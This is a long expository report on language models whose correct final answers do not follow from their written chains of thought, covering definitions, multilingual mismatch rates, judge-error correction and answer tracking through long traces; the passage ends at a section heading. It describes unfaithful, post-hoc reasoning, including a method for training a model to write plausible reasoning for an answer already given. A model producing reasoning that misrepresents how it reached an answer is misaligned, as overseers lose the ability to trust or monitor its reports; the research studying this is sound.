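# Correct Final Answers That Do Not Follow from a Language Model's Written Reasoning

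## What it means for an answer not to follow from the written reasoning

A large language model is a program that generates text in small pieces, each based on all the text before it. Users and developers often have these models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, because doing so tends to improve answers to multi-step problems. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13), adds 5, 12 and 13, and answers 30. A reader can check each step, and the answer follows from the last one.

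Sometimes the last line of the written reasoning does not yield the model's answer. For example, a model can correctly answer 30 after writing reasoning that leads to 33 or to no number.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before they reply, so the output has two parts. The first is a thinking block, which often contains false starts, checks and changes of plan. The second states the answer, often with a short explanation. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes a format in which users receive these parts separately, with blocks of thinking before blocks of ordinary text. But the thinking a user sees may not be what the model wrote. Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning and never the raw chain, so an outsider who finds a gap between the displayed thinking and the answer cannot rule out that the summary introduced it.

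### The definition

Let *T* be the reasoning text with the stated answer removed, and let the implied answer *c(T)* be the one a reader would infer from *T*. Let *a* be the stated answer and *a\** the reference answer, taken from the answer key. A response contains a mismatch when *c(T)* differs from *a*, or when *c(T)* is undefined because *T* implies no answer. This report focuses on mismatches where *a* = *a\**, meaning the stated answer is correct but the reasoning text implies a different answer or none.

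Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, use almost exactly this procedure on multiple-choice questions. They remove the final answer from each trace and have a human or model judge pick the option that the remaining text supports, or mark the text inconclusive. Each response then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the stated answer is correct and whether the text supports it. A grader who compares only *a* with *a\** cannot tell a supported correct answer from an unsupported one.

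In practice, *c* is a reader's judgement, although the notation makes it look like a function anyone could compute, and researchers give their readers different rules. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model judge extract the conclusion of the thinking text and compare it with the answer. A different or missing conclusion counts as inconsistent. A second version of the test in *CORA* asks whether the question and the thinking together entail the sentence "The final answer is *a*". *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a study of flawed student solutions, hides the answer and has a model continue the reasoning, with explicit instructions to follow the existing logic and leave the mistake uncorrected. The instruction matters because a competent reader corrects 3 × 4 = 13 almost without noticing, and then reports that the text supports the right answer. Even careful people do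 not always agree on what a text implies. Ovalle and colleagues' annotators chose the same implied answer 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.7.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the output counts as *T*. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, compare the stated answer with the conclusion of the thinking block alone. If the thinking block ends on the wrong total and the reply then solves the problem again correctly, the response has a mismatch, even though the full output contains a good argument for the answer. If *T* included everything before the stated answer, the same response might have no mismatch.

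### One problem, four forms

Three pens at 4 dollars each and one notebook at 5 dollars cost 17 dollars. In every row below, the model gives the correct final answer, 17.

| Form | Text before the stated answer | Last total in the text | Total if a reader carries the steps forward without repairing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted conclusion | 3 × 4 = 13. 13 + 5 = 18. | 18 | 18 |
| Correction inside the chain | 3 × 4 = 13. 13 + 5 = 17. | 17 | 18 |
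| Return to an abandoned attempt | 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17. No, there are two notebooks, so 12 + 5 + 5 = 22. | 22 | 22 |
| No conclusion | There are three pens at 4 dollars each. The notebook is 5 dollars. | none | 17, if the reader does the sums |

The clearest form is the contradicted conclusion, in which the written reasoning leads to one answer and the model states another. Here the reasoning leads to a payment of 18 dollars, but the model states the correct amount without mentioning the error, which makes this a silent correction.

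A correction is harder to detect when it comes one line earlier, inside the chain. A judge who looks only at the last total will find 17 and report agreement. Checking the arithmetic shows that 13 + 5 is 18, and that 17 requires a 12 the model never wrote. The model may instead have made two independent slips, the second of which happened to cancel the first, and these two lines aren't enough to rule that out. The published example from Barez and colleagues is clearer. A model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then writes that it will add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. Using 16 would give a perimeter of 33. The correct perimeter of 30 requires a hypotenuse of 13, which the model never derives in the chain.

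Barez and colleagues' triangle example is a hypothetical illustration of what may happen, but researchers have also recorded real cases. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, reproduce a solution in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that a filmgoer must set out 9 minutes before her colleague arrives, then gave the correct figure, 21, in the next step without mentioning the 9. They call such cases restoration errors. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) study such recoveries experimentally in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*.

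Returning to an abandoned attempt is different because the right answer does appear in the text. The model reached 17, gave it up for 22, and then reported 17 anyway. If it had written "there is only one notebook after all, so 17 stands", that explicit correction would have made 17 follow from the text. *TRACE* (2026), which scores chains by the structure of their arguments, lists a similar pattern among its low-scoring correct responses, in which sound early reasoning is followed by excessive self-questioning and then the original answer. Returning to an earlier answer can make a model more accurate because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, a draft that ends on a wrong conclusion may still contain correct intermediate ones.

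When the written reasoning has no conclusion, whether the answer follows depends on how much of the missing work the reader may supply. Under Cao and colleagues' rule, this response is inconsistent because there is no conclusion to extract. Under the continuation method of *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, the model would presumably do two lines of arithmetic and report 17. The disagreement is trivial for the pens and notebooks problem, but in a competition problem the missing steps may contain all the difficulty, and a reader who fills them in has solved the problem for the model.

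### Entailment, validity and faithfulness

Discussions of chain of thought often conflate entailment, validity and faithfulness. Written reasoning entails an answer, in the loose sense used here, if a reader who accepted every line would arrive at that answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of the other two. A trace is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. It is valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Because consistency with the conclusion includes entailment in validity, this section uses validity only for the steps, to keep the two separate.

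Suppose the model writes 3 × 4 = 13, misreads the notebook's price as 4, and adds 13 + 4 = 17. The two errors cancel, so the answer is correct. The reasoning is invalid, but 17 still follows from what the model wrote, so there is no mismatch. The text may also be an accurate record of how the model reached 17, if it actually used 13 and 4.

Failures of this sort can be subtle. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) use synthetic word problems in which a program can trace every quantity. In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21. If a step adds the wrong one, their checker rejects it, even though the arithmetic is sound and the answer is unaffected. Arcuschin and colleagues report a more blatant example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for which exponents *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive integers. It tried a single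 set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and claimed to have examined the problem carefully. It then concluded correctly, but without proof, that only *n* = 1 works.

Counting invalid steps is therefore a poor way to count mismatches. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 traces that contained a reasoning error and ended in a correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. Seven errors concerned supplementary claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not undermine the requested conclusion. Only two traces had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

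A chain of reasoning can be unfaithful even when it is sound. The chain "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17" is valid and entails the answer, but a model could write it after 17 was already fixed. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to do this. The training prompts reveal the correct answer and request plausible reasoning for it, while the target responses contain the same reasoning text that an ordinary baseline model trains on. A reader can't tell from that text which of the two models it came from. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for detecting unfaithful chains, accordingly instructs its model judge to assess faithfulness separately from the correctness of the steps.

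Entailment can fail without faithfulness also failing only if a faithful text has to be accurate but not complete. In the chain with no conclusion, entailment fails even though each line is true and may well describe something the model used. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls true premises followed by a conclusion that does not follow from them non-entailment, and separates this from confabulation, in which the model states false premises that do support its answer. Both appeared when the experimenters pushed a model's internal state toward a wrong answer. But a text that stops short of the answer leaves out part of how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, so by their standard the unwritten addition counts against the chain's faithfulness too.

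### Why a mismatch tells more than agreement

If the model had reached its answer only by following the written steps, the stated answer would be *c(T)*. When the stated answer differs from *c(T)*, something outside the written argument helped determine it. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their approach in similar terms, as a proof by contradiction that starts by assuming the stated reasoning is faithful.

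When a model produces its answer, it can use the question as well as the written reasoning, so it can solve the problem again without writing anything or recall a solution from its training data. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that recall explains the restoration errors they found, since the test questions were older than the models. Puduppully and colleagues demonstrated unwritten calculation by training small models on problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models learned to write irrelevant reasoning, none of which passed the checker, and still answered 82% of familiar-sized problems correctly. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with fifteen, barely above the 15% that always answering zero would score. A model can therefore reach a correct answer without using the meaning of the text it writes, at least when the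 problem is short.

The main rival explanation is a slip, in which the model was going to report 18 but wrote something else. A slip rarely produces the correct answer when the answer can be any number, though on a yes-or-no question a slip away from a wrong conclusion always does. In an invented example, one model derives its answers from its text but slips in 1 response out of 100, and a tenth of those slips give the correct answer. It therefore produces a correct answer that doesn't match its text once in 1,000 responses. A second model fixes its answers independently of its text, writes text that agrees with them 95 times in 100, and answers correctly in four of the other five. A correct answer with a mismatch is then 40 times likelier to come from the second model (4% against 0.1%), while agreement barely favours the first, by 99 to 95. Other figures would change the 40, but agreement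 stays uninformative whenever a model is good at writing reasoning that ends in the answer it is going to give.

Findings from real models give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before a monitor could tell it from the text, especially on easy recall questions. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones.

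The written reasoning may have helped produce the answer even when the answer does not follow from it. Barez and colleagues note that the step that gets the hypotenuse wrong may still have served as scaffolding for the conclusion. A model prevented from writing that step might never have reached 30. An answer that comes from outside the written argument can also still appear in the text. In the return to an abandoned attempt, the model can copy 17 from the page, but the text gives no reason for preferring it to 22.

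## How often ordinary outputs show a mismatch

In untampered outputs, a correct answer usually follows from the text before it. Among about 65,000 responses, Ovalle and colleagues found mismatches in 0.57% to 2.03% of correct English answers, depending on the model. The rate was much higher for wrong English answers, at 3.4% to 12.9%. About half of the English mismatches still came with a correct answer, because the models answered most questions correctly.

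Mismatch rates near 1% are hard to measure because a judge that wrongly flags one response in a hundred would report a 1% rate even if there were no mismatches. The raw counts therefore need some checking.

### Six models in six languages

The questions came from GlobalMMLU, a multilingual version of a standard exam-style test with four options per question. Ovalle and colleagues chose subjects that depend mainly on recalling facts, such as history, geography and government. Six open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families, prompted to think step by step, answered in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. A translation model then translated the non-English responses into English. The judge that read the texts without their final answers was Llama-4-Scout, one of the six models tested.

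The English results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Accuracy | Mismatch rate among correct answers | Mismatch rate among wrong answers | Share of all mismatches that carry a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 87.06% | 1.38% | 10.85% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.62% | 1.81% | 10.57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.98% | 1.16% | 8.88% | 47% |
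| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.12% | 0.57% | 3.40% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.77% | 2.03% | 11.61% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.14% | 1.50% | 12.89% | 44% |

Llama-4-Scout answered correctly in 87.06% of its responses, and 1.38% of those correct answers were unsupported by the written reasoning, which is 1.20% of all responses. Of the 12.94% of responses that were wrong, 10.85% had unsupported answers, which is 1.40% of all responses. In total, 2.6% of responses had unsupported answers, and 46% of those answers were correct.

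The last column also gives the accuracy of the stated answer when it doesn't match the text. This accuracy is 44% to 58%, far below the models' usual 87% to 89%, so a mismatch is a good warning that an answer may be wrong. But it is still higher than random guessing would produce. If a model picked at random among the options its text didn't support, it would be right a third of the time when the text supported a wrong option, a quarter of the time when the text supported no option, and never when the text supported the right one. Its overall accuracy would therefore be at most a third. Taken at face value, the English figures suggest that something other than luck helps the model reach the right answer.

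Qwen3-32B can run with or without a thinking block, which allows a comparison within one model. In English, thinking cut the mismatch rate from 1.16% to 0.57% among correct answers and from 8.88% to 3.40% among wrong ones. But among correct answers, it raised the rate in Hindi (from 1.04% to 1.28%) and Ukrainian (from 0.69% to 1.10%), so Ovalle and colleagues' results don't fully support their statement that the thinking version does better across languages. The English improvement among correct answers is also only about ten responses out of some 1,700. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and a thinking block that hit the limit would have left no answer to count, so the longest and perhaps messiest attempts may be missing.

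### One subject behind the Korean rate

Korean looks very different from the other languages. These are averages over the six models, with equal weight for each.

| Language | Mismatch rate among correct answers | Mismatch rate among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 7.9% | 22.5% |

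The mismatch rate among correct Korean answers ranges from 6.28% to 8.91% across models. For Llama-4-Scout, the same calculation as before puts correct but unsupported answers at 7.16% of all Korean responses, and wrong and unsupported answers at 5.42%. About 57% of its Korean mismatches therefore have a correct answer, compared with 51% to 62% for the other models.

Nearly all of the excess in Korean comes from world history questions. The judge flagged 44% to 51% of correct Korean answers in world history, compared with 1.1% to 4.0% in Korean geography. Roughly one question in eight is about world history, so a rate near 50% adds about six percentage points to the overall Korean rate. Without those questions, the Korean rate would be similar to the rates for the other languages.

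The 57% figure seems more likely to come from a fault in the data than from incoherent reasoning. The models answered around 85% of the world history questions correctly, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would reason coherently in Korean about geography but not about world history. One possible fault is that the judge saw the answer options in a different order than the models did, which would make it report mismatches in consistent responses. The published results don't establish the cause, but the 57% shouldn't be used as evidence about Korean or about reasoning in general.

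This also affects Ovalle and colleagues' main conclusion, that text in non-Latin scripts shows at least twice as much misalignment as text in Latin scripts. The difference is clear for wrong answers, particularly in Hindi and Arabic. For correct answers, almost all of the difference comes from Korean, and the Ukrainian average is slightly below the English one. In Hindi and Arabic, where models answer wrongly more often and mismatches are more common among those wrong answers, only 15% to 32% of mismatches occur with a correct answer.

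The Korean sample is also incomplete. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on public relations questions is consistent with 84 correct answers out of 110 in English but 36 out of 59 in Korean, so the count appears to omit nearly half of the Korean responses. The researchers kept only cases where "the model" returned a valid letter from A to D. If "the model" is the one being tested, the rule removes answers that a program couldn't read. If it is the judge, the rule removes every text that the judge found inconclusive, so the published rates leave out responses with no conclusion.

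### Checking the judge

Ovalle and colleagues tested the judge on 24 items where two human annotators had agreed with each other. It chose the same option as the annotators on 15 of them, or 62.5%. With so few items, the true level of agreement could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

Such low agreement is hard to reconcile with the main results. In English, the judge's reading matched the stated answer 97% to 99% of the time, which would be impossible if it misread a third of ordinary responses. The 24 items may have been unusually difficult, or the annotators may often have found a text inconclusive where the judge named an option. Under its instructions, the judge must choose the most likely option even when the support is "weak, confused, ambiguous, or based on assumptions". If this explains the low agreement, the judge would miss real mismatches, and the true rates would be higher than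 the published ones.

One of the two examples printed in the paper suggests the opposite. Qwen2.5-32B, answering in Ukrainian, had to choose where population growth has been fastest from two options for Africa and two for Asia. It rejected option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, then selected D, which describes Africa's growth as steady. The judge answered A but gave the model's reasons for D. If the model's stated answer was D, as its last line suggests, the judge's answer caused a consistent response to be counted as a mismatch.

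The other example looks like a real mismatch. Llama-3.3-70B was asked in Korean what fraction of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. It wrote that it could choose 40% or 55% but that "more data is necessary". The judge called this inconclusive, and it would not have supported any answer letter the model then gave.

Translation also introduces errors. A native Spanish speaker checked 30 translated responses and found errors in two, or about 7%. Most translation errors won't change which option a text supports, but the mismatch rate among correct Spanish answers is only 0.66% to 2.37%, so a few that do would matter. The researchers describe no similar check for Korean. English needs no translation, so its figures are the most reliable of the six.

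Because the judge sees the question and the options, its own knowledge may also affect its verdict. When the text is unclear, a judge that knows the correct answer may read the text as supporting it. That would hide mismatches among correct final answers and create them among wrong ones, so some of the gap between the two rates could come from the judge.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

There is a standard way to adjust a count when the error rates of the test are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real mismatches that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of consistent responses that it correctly passes. If *p* is the true mismatch rate and *q* is the rate the judge reports, then

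*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

The first term counts real mismatches that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Ovalle and colleagues report neither number, so this example assumes a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 90%. Llama-4-Scout's rate of 1.38% among correct English answers then becomes (0.0138 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0038 / 0.89, or about 0.4%. Out of 10,000 correct answers, about 43 would be real mismatches, and the judge would catch 38 of them. It would also flag 100 consistent responses by mistake, which is 1% of them, for a total of 138 flags.

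The rate among wrong answers rises only slightly, from 10.85% to 11.1%. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates rates below a certain point and understates rates above it, which is why correction affects the two rates differently. With the values assumed here, that point is 9.1%. Correcting both rates therefore changes the share of mismatches that come with a correct answer, as this table shows for Llama-4-Scout in English, with sensitivity held at 90%.

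| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate among correct answers | Corrected rate among wrong answers | Share of mismatches with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 12.1% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 1.0% | 11.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 21% |
| 98.5% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms alone would produce more flags than the judge reported, so the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of peer review, sets such results to zero. Even at a specificity of 99%, the formula gives a negative number for Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose uncorrected rate is 0.57%.

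The interpretation of this result depends on a difference of one percentage point in the judge's specificity. If specificity is perfect, unsupported answers are right 46% of the time, which is more than luck would explain, but if it is 99%, they are right 21% of the time, which is no better than blind guessing. Twenty-four test items are too few to distinguish these cases. A judge would have to pass roughly 300 consistent responses without a false alarm before anyone could be confident that its specificity was above 99%. Even *AutoRubric* (2025), whose judge looks for mismatches in models that handle images as well as text, reports a hand check of only 100 predictions.

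The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on all texts, which is doubtful when some are originals and others are translations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

Human readers avoid some of these problems, and one small count by experts gives a similar order of magnitude. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports correct answers without a valid argument in 2 of 237 physics traces, or 0.8%.

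Counts of this kind also leave out most silent corrections inside the chain, which a judge who doesn't check the steps will usually pass.

### Why multiple choice allows more mismatches

Language models seem to reach correct answers through bad reasoning very rarely on mathematics problems with open answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution and judged both the reasoning and the answer. Disagreement between the two judgments was "extremely low across all models".

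The same paper reports a very different result for a task with only two possible answers. Models read two responses to a request, wrote a critique, and said which was better. When they chose correctly, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to make such comparisons.

A flawed critique can still support the choice that follows it, so these figures are not mismatch rates. In one printed example, a model compares two accounts of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. A human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. The model missed those errors, which were the main reason to prefer the first account, but its choice still follows from what it wrote.

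Wang and colleagues' explanation, the number of possible answers, also applies to mismatches. Suppose a model fails to reach a conclusion in 4% of its responses and then guesses. With two options, half of those guesses are right, so 2% of all responses are correct but unsupported. With four options it is 1%, close to what the judge reported for English. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, it is 0.004%, or one response in 25,000. Real models don't guess uniformly, and a good partial argument rules out some answers, but a model is still much less likely to be right by accident when the problem asks for an open numerical answer. Some developers therefore remove multiple-choice questions from their training data or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer. For the same reason, an unsupported correct answer is stronger evidence of recall or unwritten calculation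 in an open problem than in a multiple-choice one.

Besides the number of options, arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions differ in how the model gets from its reasoning to its answer. In an arithmetic problem, the answer is usually the last thing the model computes in its reasoning, so it only has to copy it. In a multiple-choice question, the model also has to match its conclusion to a letter, and it can discuss four options at length without choosing one.

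*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which the reasoning supports the correct answer but the stated answer is wrong. In its experiment, a user keeps pressing Qwen3-32B to change a correct answer. When the stated answer first turned wrong, the reasoning still supported the right one in about 50% of cases on two multiple-choice sets, 32% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 55% on questions with short free-form answers. If only the number of possible answers mattered, the free-form rate should have been close to the arithmetic rate. Whether the reasoning and answer can disagree therefore seems to depend on whether the answer is simply the last step of the calculation. The number of possible answers then determines how often an answer that disagrees with the reasoning is right.

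The MATH-500 result is also weakened by its reliance on a model judge. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only 73% of 49 hand-labelled critiques correctly when asked directly whether each was sound. Checking mathematics against a reference solution is easier than judging critiques, but a lenient judge would also find almost no disagreement.

### Newer models

*TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) reports findings that seem at first to contradict the MATH-500 result. The researchers tested six small open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They took each finished piece of reasoning, closed it, added the words "The final answer is", and had the same model complete the sentence. The new answer matched the original in 87.6% of cases where the original was correct, but in only 24.7% of cases where it was wrong.

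The model therefore did not reproduce 12.4% of its correct answers from its own reasoning, many times the rate in the other counts. But most of these are probably not mismatches in the sense used here. The new answer was limited to 16 tokens, so a long expression might not fit. The procedure also discards anything the model wrote in its answer stage, where it may have finished the solution. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the forced ending can change what the model does. Random variation explains little of the gap. When Qwen3-8B chose its most likely token at every step in both the original run and the repeat, it still reproduced only 77% of its MATH-500 answers, counting both correct and wrong ones.

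The difference between correct and wrong answers is more informative than either figure alone. In the multilingual study, too, wrong answers were much more likely than correct ones not to follow from their reasoning. This test had no outside judge whose bias towards the right answer could create the difference, although the model itself might favour the right answer when it completes the sentence. Wrong answers may also include more reasoning that never reached a conclusion.

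*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, July 2026) tested three larger recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, on questions used in AI safety research, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. On 100 open-ended questions about moral uncertainty, the judge found inconsistency in about 1% of responses from Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the models' own nature and situation, the rates ranged from 2% to 26%. These rates cover all responses, not just correct ones, and many of the moral questions have no correct answer.

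Santano also uses a broader definition of a mismatch than the other studies. In most of the flagged responses, the reasoning was absent or too thin to have produced the answer. Few reached one conclusion and stated another. Gemini had the highest rate, 26%, but it shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which may account for some of the thinness. GPT-5.4 was excluded because the researcher's settings returned no reasoning.

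On a test set of 60 examples, most of them edited to contain a known fault, the judge found 71% of the faults, and 96% of its flags were correct. The second figure would be lower on ordinary outputs, where faults are much rarer and false alarms would make up more of the flags. The judge passed all 15 test examples that were plainly consistent, but with so few examples, its false alarm rate could still be well over 10%.

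At least one of the published flags is debatable. Asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill unknown organisms, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it should refuse, perhaps with some general remarks. It ended its reasoning with "We'll do a brief refusal" and then refused briefly. The judge marked this as inconsistent because the general remarks were missing.

Another flagged response shows a clearer mismatch. The question was which stage of Gemini's development a fragment of software build files would come from. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini first favoured pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but then switched to evaluation because of the question's wording. Its final answer was still pretraining.

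## Answers that match an earlier attempt in a long trace

In that last example, Gemini's answer matched the option it had first favoured and then given up. A long thinking block can contain several candidate answers, so a model has many chances to give an answer that matches one it gave up. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), which describes a system for scoring reasoning steps, reports that models also repeat subgoals in their thinking blocks and make suppositions they may never resolve.

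"The conclusion of the reasoning" could mean the last answer in the text, the most frequent answer, or the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Many thinking blocks contain no explicit answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found an explicit answer in only 34.0% of thinking blocks. Its tests involved false statements about the images, so the share may differ for ordinary questions.

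### Tracking the candidates

To see how a model's answer develops, researchers cut the trace at successive points and have the model answer from each one. This gives a sequence of answers A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the answer after the first *i* segments. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used an early version of this method, cutting after each sentence to find when the answer stopped changing. Later studies cut at fixed intervals or at words that suggest a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025).

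In this invented trace, a model works out how many diagonals an octagon has. The correct answer is 20.

| Segment | Text | Candidate after this segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each corner has 5 diagonals. 8 × 5 = 40, but that counts each diagonal twice, so 20. | 20 |
| 2 | Wait, each pair of corners gives a line, so 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28. | 28 |
| 3 | Check: 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. | 28 |
| 4 | Hmm, that includes the sides. Each corner has 5 diagonals, so 8 × 5 = 40. | 40 |

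The model then replies "20", which matches neither the last candidate (40) nor the most frequent one (28).

The table assumes that the model, when stopped, gives the number it has just written, but a real model might not. If it could continue reasoning after segment 3, a competent model would probably subtract the eight sides included in 28 and answer 20. It might also reach 20 after segment 4. All four candidates could then be 20, even though the text reaches 28 and 40. Candidate tracking measures what the model would answer, while the implied answer is what the text supports, and the two are most likely to differ in the responses this report is about. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) partly addresses this problem by checking whether the correct answer already appears in the shortened trace. If it does, the model may have copied it.

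The results also depend on whether the model has to answer immediately. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave part of it to a second, usually stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the second model was given the first 80% of each trace. It was right 16.4% to 24.6% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 25.5% to 50.3% of the time if it could keep reasoning.

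### The most frequent candidate

In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) tested whether the most frequent candidate is a better answer than the one the model states. They gave seven open-weight models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They split each trace at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and had the same model finish the solution from every split. They tried this with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and with it sampling more freely.

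Taking the most frequent answer raised accuracy by up to 13.33 percentage points (a net gain of four problems) on the 2024 problems and 10 points (a net gain of three) on the 2025 problems. Some of this gain may come from having more tokens to finish. Each call to the model allowed 8,192 new tokens, so an original trace could run out before reaching an answer, while a continuation from late in that trace had another 8,192.

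Hammoud and colleagues also report that they never saw a correct last answer when the answer the model reached most often was wrong. But their accuracy figures contradict this. Switching from the last answer to the most frequent one lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy on the 2024 problems by 6.66 points, or two problems, so at least two correct last answers must have been paired with wrong most frequent ones. QwQ-32B lost one problem on the 2025 set in the same way. The researchers suggest that these drops may be noise, but the cases exist whatever caused them. Perhaps they meant the observation to cover only the problems they plotted.

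These cases aren't necessarily mismatches. The study uses "last answer" to mean the model's stated answer, and doesn't separately record what the text had concluded just before it. In the octagon example, the last answer would be 20, and the comparison wouldn't show that the thinking block ended on 40.

Their measure of how much the candidates vary is more useful here. They calculate the entropy

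*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of candidates equal to *a*. If every candidate is the same, the entropy is 0. In the octagon sequence, one answer has a share of one half and two have a quarter each, which gives 1.5 bits. Average entropy was lower on problems the models answered correctly. Correct answers therefore tend to come from traces with few competing candidates, which leaves fewer opportunities to end on one answer and state another.

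### Correct candidates that come and go

A model can also reach the right answer early and then change to a wrong one. Ballon and colleagues compared the answers that five models gave with no reasoning and with a complete trace. Answers changed from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and on 4% to 5% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten options per question. More answers changed from wrong to right, so reasoning still improved accuracy overall.

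A correct answer partway through a trace doesn't show that the model had solved the problem. If a model guessed independently at nine intermediate points, it would hit the right answer at least once 92% of the time on a question with four options, and 61% of the time with ten. A real model's successive guesses are related, so the true figures should be lower, but on hard questions many correct intermediate answers will still be lucky guesses.

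The tracking method can also change the measured answer. Qwen3-8B used LaTeX boxes for answers in 27% of its traces. Because Ballon and colleagues forced the model to reply with a single token, this formatting pushed it towards option A, and its measured accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace. Comparing those forced answers with the model's normal replies would show many mismatches caused by the tracking method.

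In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) replace the single candidate with a distribution over answers. They cut each trace every 16 tokens, sample 16 continuations from each point, and record the share that reach each answer. A return occurs when an answer loses the largest share and later regains it.

They call a correct response a detour success if the right answer leads at the start, loses the lead, and regains it by the end. The model returns to an earlier answer, but its reasoning favours that answer by the end. In a fragile success, the model states the right answer although a different answer leads at the end of the trace. For example, if 50% of continuations from the complete trace give 28 and 40% give the right answer, 20, the model will still answer correctly in two runs out of five.

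Some apparent fragile successes will be measurement error. If the right answer has a true share of 60% and a single rival has the other 40%, the rival will come out ahead in 14% of samples of 16 continuations. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Bigelow and colleagues that much of the apparent movement in such estimates was sampling noise. The traces were also short, with a limit of 600 tokens, and most of the sixteen models were not reasoning models. Even so, the models that did best on a task had fewer switches and returns than average for that task, which fits the lower entropy that Hammoud and colleagues found.

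### Announced and unannounced returns

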